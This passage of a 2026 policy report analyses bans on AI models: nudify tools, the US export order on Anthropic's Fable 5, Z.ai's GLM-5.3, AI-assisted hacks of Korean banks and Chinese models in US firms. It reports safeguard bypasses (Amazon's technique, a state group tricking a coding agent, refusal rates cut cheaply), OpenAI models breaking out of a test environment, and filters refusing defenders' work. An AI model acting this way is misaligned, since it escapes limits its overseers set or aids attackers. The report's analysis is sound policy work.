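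Legislators have given less attention to advertising, although nudify services depend on it. Journalists have documented thousands of the services' advertisements on Instagram, and Meta sued the company behind one network in June 2025. That month San Francisco's city attorney announced that his office had shut down ten nudify websites. In July the Indicator still found 85 to examine, of which 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Nobody has published comparable counts of advertisements from before and after the bans, so it is unclear whether people now see fewer of them.

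Convictions are a poor measure of the bans so far. Police were arresting people for AI-generated abuse images before any of the tool bans took effect. In early 2025 they made dozens of arrests linked to one international group, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The new British offence lets prosecutors charge someone who supplies a tool but never makes an image. By early December it had been in force for only five months, and the EU ban for only a few days, so few cases could have reached a verdict.

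No study has yet isolated these laws' effect on the number of victims. The technology improved while governments were acting, and payment firms, app stores and journalists applied pressure at the same time. Ding and colleagues leave the question of how Civitai's ban affected other websites and apps to future research. The Internet Watch Foundation's figures can't show the effect of the British and European tool bans because they end before those bans began. Even if the number of videos rises again in 2026, it might have risen faster without the bans.

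Researchers could use the different starting dates as one way to find out. For five months, England and Wales had a ban on supplying these tools while the EU's had not yet begun. As with the chip rule, researchers could compare visits to nudify sites from Britain and from several EU countries before June 2026 and during those months, though VPN use would make any fall in Britain look larger than it was. Asking pupils in both places the same survey questions would take longer, but it would also count victims of people who use downloaded models and never visit a website.

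## Case evidence: restricted American models, open Chinese models and cyberattacks in 2026

Hacking is a harder test of a regional ban than sexual deepfakes are, because a bank that loses its customers' data may never learn which country the thief was in, while a school can often find out which pupil faked a picture of a classmate. In 2026 the United States briefly restricted two closed models because of their hacking ability, and a Chinese company published an open-weight model after holding it back for safety work. Somebody then used several AI models to break into South Korean financial firms.

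### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

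The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, the Miami Herald reports, but didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

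| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence | No customers |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No immediate change |
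| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: approved organisations |

The second letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. The company had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. As with Grok, pressure on one company changed a closed model for all its users.

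It is less clear that the order prevented any attacks. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on weaker models, several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same demonstration code. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked on 18 June whether unrestricted open-weight models had the ability that worried the department.

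If Anthropic is right, an attacker could have downloaded a model with the ability shown in the Amazon report at any time during the 18 days of controls. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have feared that a better version of the technique would unlock much more, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities.

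### Whether answering a question is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told reporters that the department had never used this power. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers use by the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia, although the letter applied to every country.

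Lawyers also doubt whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

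The government's best argument may be that foreign laboratories could use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay describes this argument as unconvincing. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the original code from them.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

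American export rules exclude most material that its owner has published for everyone. They therefore tend to exempt open-weight models, even though these pose the greater practical risk and giving a foreigner a model's weights is a much clearer release of technology than answering a question. The government used a legally doubtful power against models that their developer could switch off within hours, but it had no comparable order for a file that an American developer had already published.

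### GLM-5.2 and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 while the American restriction was in force. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) dates the release to 13 June, the day after the order, though CAISI and the model's Hugging Face page date the weights to 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the order because Z.ai advertised access without borders under the permissive MIT licence. They give two more examples: Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promised customers a model free of export-control risk.

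Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in four days, so the order affected at most the timing and advertising of its release. These examples show that the order gave Anthropic's competitors a selling point. To measure leakage, someone would have to count how many customers switched and how many stayed away after Fable 5 returned. GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute for Fable 5 at hacking, since it performed only as well in CAISI's tests as a model Anthropic had released in February.

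Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. The company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai admitted it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. During those two weeks, Z.ai could still choose its users, monitor them and repair the safeguards. The weights were public by 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment.

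Two weeks gave defenders little time. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. It offered free scans to maintainers of open-source software. Even after the extra safety work, Anthropic's testers got past the model's refusals in most of their attempts.

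In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China treat the model as a turning point. In the foreword, they cite a September finding by an unnamed American developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The source is almost certainly the September post by Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues, who made the same comparison.

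Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which matters when judging the claim. The comparison also used only one benchmark, and similar scores on it don't show that the two models are equally capable at every stage of a real intrusion. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The benchmark supports that conclusion, but on Epoch AI's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 was still at least six months behind.

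### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest, discovered an intrusion on 30 September. The Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, gave the attacker's internet addresses to other companies, and six of them found intrusions too (iXBT's *Южная Корея приостановила смягчение банковской киберзащиты после атак с ИИ* (2026)). As of 5 October, the known victims were seven firms and more than 67,000 people (Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026)). By 14 October, the count was 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026)).

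KB Kookmin Bank's first count was much too low, while the other banks' early figures changed little or not at all. The later figures below come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* and The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026).

| Company | Customers affected, first count | Customers affected, later count |
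|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | about 40,000 | 43,246 |
| Shinhan Bank | about 25,000 | 25,729 |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 | 2,210 |
| Hana Bank | 89 | 89 |

The thieves took names, contact details and resident registration numbers. By mid-October the regulator had found no leak of the account or card numbers that criminals need for fraudulent payments (Dong-Ilbo's *ＡＩ利用の疑いあるハッキング、金融１６社で個人情報１０万件流出* (2026)). Customers still face a lasting risk, because a caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as the bank.

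More companies reported breaches in late October, including Daishin Securities, which lost the data of 38,490 customers. Investigators also detected North Korean internet addresses. Nobody has shown that the same person was responsible, so these cases shouldn't be counted together.

The best public evidence about the first wave comes from findings that the security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server running ARTEX, a Chinese program that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses. The attacker left files on that server and on a second one in Hong Kong, including records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that the attacker ran other sessions with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok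 4.6.

CrowdStrike concluded "with moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The evidence pointing to any one person is weaker. In one session, somebody asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in the Chinese province of Guangdong, after entering a birth date that would make the person 19 (The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

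A Korean security company, Logpresso, connected a Telegram account in those files to a Chinese group that overloads websites for paying customers. The company warned that the connection doesn't prove who broke into the banks (The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*). Police found that most of the 28 internet addresses in the case served to hide the attacker's location. China's foreign ministry said it didn't know the details and that China opposes hacking (TVN24's *Cyberataki na banki. Trop prowadzi do Chin*).

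### Did the attacker need open weights?

The House committees call South Korea an "early warning" about Chinese open-weight models. The attacker used two of these models, but the attacks may not have depended on published weights. ARTEX is software that sends its requests to whichever model the user chooses, and its settings accept access keys for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's services (SBS' *금융권 해킹 '아르텍스' 뜯어보니…딥시크 연동 확인*). The attacker therefore probably reached DeepSeek's model through an online service, perhaps one that resells access, although no public evidence confirms this. Such a service can exist whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

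The attacker also used at least one closed model, Grok 4.6. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's Claude models were involved. Reuters and Infosecurity Magazine report that the attacker asked Claude where to sell Korean data, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so the question may have gone to one of those.

Attackers had used a closed model in an earlier case. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work of attacking about 30 organisations. Closed access did not prevent the campaign, but it allowed Anthropic to detect it. Z.ai could not have detected the Korean attacker's activity if the attacker had run GLM-5.3 on a private machine.

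Open weights could still have served as a fallback if the online services had closed the attacker's accounts. CrowdStrike's published findings don't show whether any service tried to close them.

### What a Korean ban could have changed

South Korea had already restricted DeepSeek once. In February 2025 its data protection authority had the company suspend new downloads of its app because of how it handled personal data. Existing users could keep using the app, the website stayed open, and downloads resumed in late April. The suspension addressed Korean users' privacy, so it did nothing to stop an attack on Korean banks 17 months later.

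A much stricter ban would probably have failed too. If the attacker was in China, as CrowdStrike's evidence suggests but doesn't prove, Korean law could not in practice have stopped him from using DeepSeek. Blocking DeepSeek's website on Korean networks wouldn't have affected a server in Hong Kong. If the attacker was in South Korea, he was already breaking the law against hacking, and a second offence for using a forbidden model would have added little deterrence.

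Like published weights, ARTEX would have been hard to restrict because users had their own copies, which did not depend on the developer's page. The developer stopped distributing the program after the attacks and said he would close its source code. By then the Korean security company AhnLab had found about 600 internet addresses running it, according to World Journal's *南韓銀行接連遭駭 中國AI開源工具疑遭駭客濫用*. Many of these addresses probably belonged to legitimate security testers.

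The Korean government had more influence over the banks. By 8 October, inspectors had found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms. KB Kookmin had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 IT employees and expected to spend only 60% of its security budget for the year. Shinhan plans to spend nearly three times as much on security in 2027 as it budgeted for 2026. Better security would help against an attacker using any model, or none, but a larger budget may not help a bank much if it leaves much of the money unspent.

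A Korean rule also limits how banks can defend themselves with AI. Financial firms must keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which makes it hard to use an outside AI service. Regulators had relaxed the rule for 49 companies in 2026 and were about to relax it for 75 more, but they postponed that step after the attacks began. The regulator's chairman, Lee Eog-won, nevertheless told parliament that banks had no choice but to use AI against AI, and that the government was still considering easing the rule.

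A bank could avoid part of this conflict by running an open-weight model inside its own isolated network. If South Korea banned Chinese open-weight models, its banks would lose the one that CAISI rated best at this kind of work. They could still use weaker ones from other countries, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Do bans disarm defenders?

The clearest example of a defender relying on an open-weight model is from July 2026, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had broken in while running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment.

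Such refusals are partly deliberate. An investigator may have to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which can look like a request for help with an attack. Anthropic says its filters block requests that could be either defensive or harmful, and some that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added after the June order blocks even more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 may not have been among the models that refused Hugging Face, but the episode shows that pressure to make a closed model safer can also make it less useful to defenders.

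People who oppose bans on open-weight models argue from cases like this that criminals would keep using a forbidden model, while banks and hospitals would obey the law and delete it. The defenders would then depend on closed services that might refuse their requests or suddenly become unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument to whole countries. They see access to leading models as increasingly important for national cyber defence, and the June order as proof that Washington can withdraw it from allies without warning. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and continued investment in basic security.

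The usual reply is that governments and developers can give trusted defenders access to closed models with fewer safeguards. Project Glasswing already does this, and Z.ai did something similar during its two-week delay. Under such a scheme, Hugging Face could have investigated the break-in with a more capable model than GLM-5.2. The developer could also cut off any defender who misused the model.

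But the June order exposed a weakness in approved access. For two weeks it cut off Mythos 5 even for Glasswing's partners, whom Anthropic had chosen because they do defensive work. The government first restored access to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. A small savings bank in Seoul would have been a low priority. It might also not know that it needs access until the day of an attack, when it has no time to apply.

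Approved access could meet some of these objections if governments guaranteed it by treaty and admitted security companies that work for smaller clients. A ban could also let licensed defenders keep open-weight models for emergencies. Neither arrangement would help an organisation that was overlooked during approval.

The argument for open models also has gaps. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, but few hospitals or savings banks could have set up GLM-5.2 during an attack. A free model would not have made up for KB Kookmin's shortage of security staff. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves attribute most successful intrusions to basic security failings, and warn that AI may find flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

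How much a ban harms defenders also depends on which country imposes it. If South Korea alone banned GLM-5.3, Korean defenders would lose a model that foreign attackers still had. If China had stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights, neither group would have had the model, at least until another developer published a similar one. A longer delay before publication would favour defenders more than either ban, if the early users included maintainers of widely used software and the security companies that protect smaller firms.

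## Case evidence: tracing Chinese models inside American companies

South Korea couldn't have stopped a hacker abroad from using GLM-5.3. If the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, it could at least punish American companies that disobeyed, but officials would first have to find out which companies use the models. In 2026 two House committees examined three companies, while the Trump administration debated what to restrict.

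The debate grew more urgent after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for website programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi's success had revived efforts inside the administration to effectively ban foreign open models.

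### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The committees began in April by writing to Airbnb, the short-term rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models each company used, why it had chosen them, and what contact it had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July they added the delivery company DoorDash.

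The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published their findings on 20 November. They drew on documents, written answers and briefings from the companies, and on classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three companies illustrative and, at least in the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, don't accuse them of breaking any law.

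Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI still runs "overwhelmingly" on American models.

DoorDash had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had made what it called "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs for each. Anysphere had built Composer 2, its main model for Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

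| Company | Chinese models in use | Public evidence outside the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models | Its chief executive said in October 2025 that it was "relying a lot" on Qwen |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | A co-founder said it sent some internal tasks to Kimi |
| Anysphere | Kimi K2.5, as the base of Composer 2 | An independent developer identified the base model |

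The committees cited the Airbnb remark when they opened their inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), so the investigation doesn't show that officials could find a company that had kept quiet. But officials can learn a lot by asking. The co-founder had mentioned one model at DoorDash, and the company's answers disclosed 25 families. The committees relied on DoorDash's own count, though, which left out every model below the $5,000 threshold.

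### Why an altered model is hard to recognise

A company can download a model for its own use without signing a contract with the developer or paying it anything. Airbnb and DoorDash had done neither, so an auditor looking for payments to China would have found none. A company can also fine-tune the model, rename it and sell it inside another product. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a firm that rents a language service from a second firm, which built the service on Qwen, and so use a Chinese model without knowing it.

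Someone who has both model files can often show that the models are related, because fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights only slightly, even though it changes the file's digital fingerprint. But Anysphere keeps Composer 2's weights private, so its customers see only the model's answers. Those are weaker evidence, since developers train models on one another's outputs and a model may give the wrong name when asked what it is.

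Published models are easier to examine. When the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in 2026, users noticed that its configuration file, which tells other software how to load the weights, named the architecture of DeepSeek V3. But an architecture is only a design, and a developer could copy it and train new weights from scratch. A developer could also rename the entries in the file to hide a model's origin. To establish that one model was built from another, a regulator would have to compare the weights themselves.

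Even a regulator with full access would need a rule for models with both American and Chinese origins. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several smaller models made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs. The Llama versions have American weights altered by Chinese training. If an American company did the same thing with its own copy of R1, its model would contain none of R1's weights but would have learned from R1's answers. Whether a ban on Chinese models covered that model would depend on how legislators defined "Chinese model".

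### What usage figures miss

OpenRouter, an American service that sends customers' requests to whichever AI model they choose, publishes some of the best usage data. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't appear in these figures. The committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are.

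Price differences make spending figures even more misleading. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Suppose Chinese models process 60 of every 100 tokens, and the American models that process the other 40 cost the full 30 times as much. The Chinese models' share of spending is then

60 / (60 + 40 × 30) ≈ 5%.

OpenRouter's token figures may also exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole American market. Its customers want to switch between models, often to save money, while a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI may never use the service. But the figures leave out private use of Chinese models too, so the 60% could be too high or too low.

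Download counts cover some private use but overstate the number of users. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, according to the committees.

### What each tool can reach

The American government already has power over some of this use and has considered extending that power. The table shows the position as of early December 2026.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What escapes | Status |
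|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone exporting controlled American goods or technology to a listed company | Downloads of that company's published models | Z.ai is listed |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their contractors | Other private use | In force for DeepSeek only |
| Liability for hosts | American hosts | Foreign hosts and private copies | Considered, not adopted |
| Public disclosure | Companies using Chinese models | Use that a company doesn't know about | Under discussion in November |
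| AI bill of materials | Suppliers required to provide one | False or incomplete entries | Recommended by the committees |
| General ban | Everyone in the United States | Existing copies and unrecognised derivatives | Considered, not adopted |

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what listed foreign companies can obtain from the United States. In 2025 the department considered adding DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Listing a company has little effect on the weights it publishes. Z.ai's listing makes American chips harder for it to buy but doesn't prohibit Americans from downloading GLM-5.3.

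The government has gone furthest in procurement. In an order dated 24 July, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains. It excludes national security systems, which fall under other authorities. Some states had already barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025.

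The order makes contractors do much of the tracing. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many of them must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work. They have three business days to report anything they find. The order took effect in July, but the government didn't publish it until 20 October, so contractors had little chance to comply before then.

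Contractors may also be unsure what counts as use. After the government excluded the software company Acronis AG under the same kind of order, National Law Review warned that contractors had to guess what "use" meant. A contractor could reasonably be unsure, for example, whether to report that an engineer asked a DeepSeek model to explain an error message and then wrote the government's program herself.

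The order does not cover other Chinese developers. Reuters reported in September that an American government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. They also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

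Liability for hosts would reach far more private companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order to create such liability. War on the Rocks warns that extra compliance duties could push developers towards Chinese hosts that don't screen models at all, which would send the developers' data to China.

Under the disclosure plan, companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters learned of the plan from three people but couldn't establish whether it was gaining support. The plan wouldn't directly restrict the use of Chinese models, so its effect would depend on how customers react. Airbnb has a public reputation to protect, but a firm that makes billing software for warehouses may not mind disclosing. Under such a rule, Anysphere would have had to tell its customers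 that it used Kimi, which an outside developer revealed instead.

An AI bill of materials lists a product's components, like an ingredients label. The analyst Gogia, quoted by longform.social, wants it to record the original model, every later version, the training data and where the model runs, and to be continually updated. This could help the hospital that unknowingly bought Qwen, if every supplier in the chain told the truth. A regulator could punish American suppliers for false entries, but would have less success with an anonymous developer who uploaded an altered model under a new name.

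By early December none of the last three tools was in force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models without permission, but Reuters found in November that officials had taken no punitive action. A joint government advisory in September accused six Chinese developers of such distillation but did not ban their models. Axios reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models does not, by its terms, restrict open models after release. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing The New York Times, reports that the administration considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after technology companies objected.

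### Security, dependence and the Huawei precedent

The committees compare Chinese models with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Supporters of restrictions want to act before Chinese models become as common.

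A model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, as the committees point out, but it may be easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out its Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A small utility that depends on a vendor might need much longer than DoorDash or Cursor, which have many engineers.

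If Moonshot raised its prices or Beijing stopped exports, an American company that had already downloaded a model would lose only future versions, though that matters because models become outdated within months. The committees note that some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk to customers' data (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)), but local hosting doesn't remove flaws in the weights. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company that never tested such requests could miss the problem.

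Uren finds the committees' account of these risks vague, because any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss. Supporters can reply that Chinese law gives Beijing unusual power over developers, so an American company has more reason to fear deliberate faults in Chinese models. DoorDash said that it treats models' outputs as untrusted and checks that model files have not changed since it approved them. The file check can catch later tampering but not a fault that the developer trained into the original model.

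### Competition, open models and commercial interests

Technology companies argued against restrictions in letters of 22 and 24 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among the supporters of the 24 July letter, which warned that broad controls would reduce competition and make businesses more dependent on closed services (TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026)). The Atlantic Council also opposes a ban and wants rules that don't favour one way of releasing a model over another.

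In their letter to DoorDash, the committees accepted that Chinese models can offer lower costs and more customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones. They therefore propose a national programme that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing and government customers. If the programme produced a model as good and as cheap as the Chinese ones, companies would have less reason to evade a ban, or might switch without one.

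Most participants in this debate have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many of the letter's supporters want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The article also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the company opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse. SpaceX, which signed, owns Cursor and the Grok models that could replace Kimi in Cursor.

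Because of these interests, a company's stated position is weak evidence of what harm a ban would cause or prevent, though either side's arguments could still be right.

### Banning by origin or by danger

The industry letters defended open models in general, while the administration objected mainly to Chinese ones. A ban by country of origin addresses dependence on China and the fear of hidden faults. It would cover the Qwen model that summarises Airbnb's support calls, even though that model is unlikely to help anyone attack a bank, but not an American open-weight model with the hacking ability of GLM-5.3.

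The committees also cite dangers that don't depend on which supplier American companies choose. Testers reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. An American ban wouldn't stop an attacker abroad from doing the same.

A ban based on how dangerous a model is would require somebody to test the models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found results that matched a specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by their launch date (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). Developers may have run tests privately, but a regulator can't base a decision on results it hasn't seen.

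CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The 857 models came out at an average of about three a week, so the department would have to choose which ones to test. CNAS would judge models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones. That standard would apply equally well to American open-weight models, although CNAS's proposal is about Chinese systems. A public assessment can warn companies without banning anything, but three days is little time to find a fault that appears only in response to unusual requests.

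Either kind of ban is easier to enforce in government than across the whole economy. An agency can make disclosure a condition of payment, inspect the product and refuse to renew the contract. Enforcement is harder in critical infrastructure because much of it is private, but power companies and water utilities are a small share of American businesses and are already regulated. Officials could require bills of materials for the systems that control a power grid without requiring them for restaurant booking software. The rule would still depend on vendors knowing what is in their products, and a utility with few technical staff could rarely verify what vendors report.

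## Historical comparisons: encryption code, gun files and ozone-depleting chemicals

American officials want to restrict Chinese models that people have already copied. The same problem arose with encryption software in the 1990s and with designs for 3D-printed guns in 2013. Chemicals can't be copied over the internet, but the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, shows how a treaty can bring in countries that would rather stay out.

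### Encryption controls and PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. President Clinton then moved most licensing to the Commerce Department, but the controls continued. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications.

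In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules covered electronic files but not printed books, so his supporters printed PGP's source code (the text that programmers write) and legally shipped the books to Europe. Volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

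Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions violated the First Amendment. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the court reasoned that programming language is speech, but stressed that not all software is expression. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and that the government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place.

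Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. Officials told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but might need a licence to export it electronically. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said judges should weigh what the code can do against national security, and it sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under the new rules.

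Those rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review. Anyone could post source code online if they notified the government.

### What the encryption controls achieved

PGP's spread makes the controls look futile, but they affected most people's software for years. Companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had

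2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26

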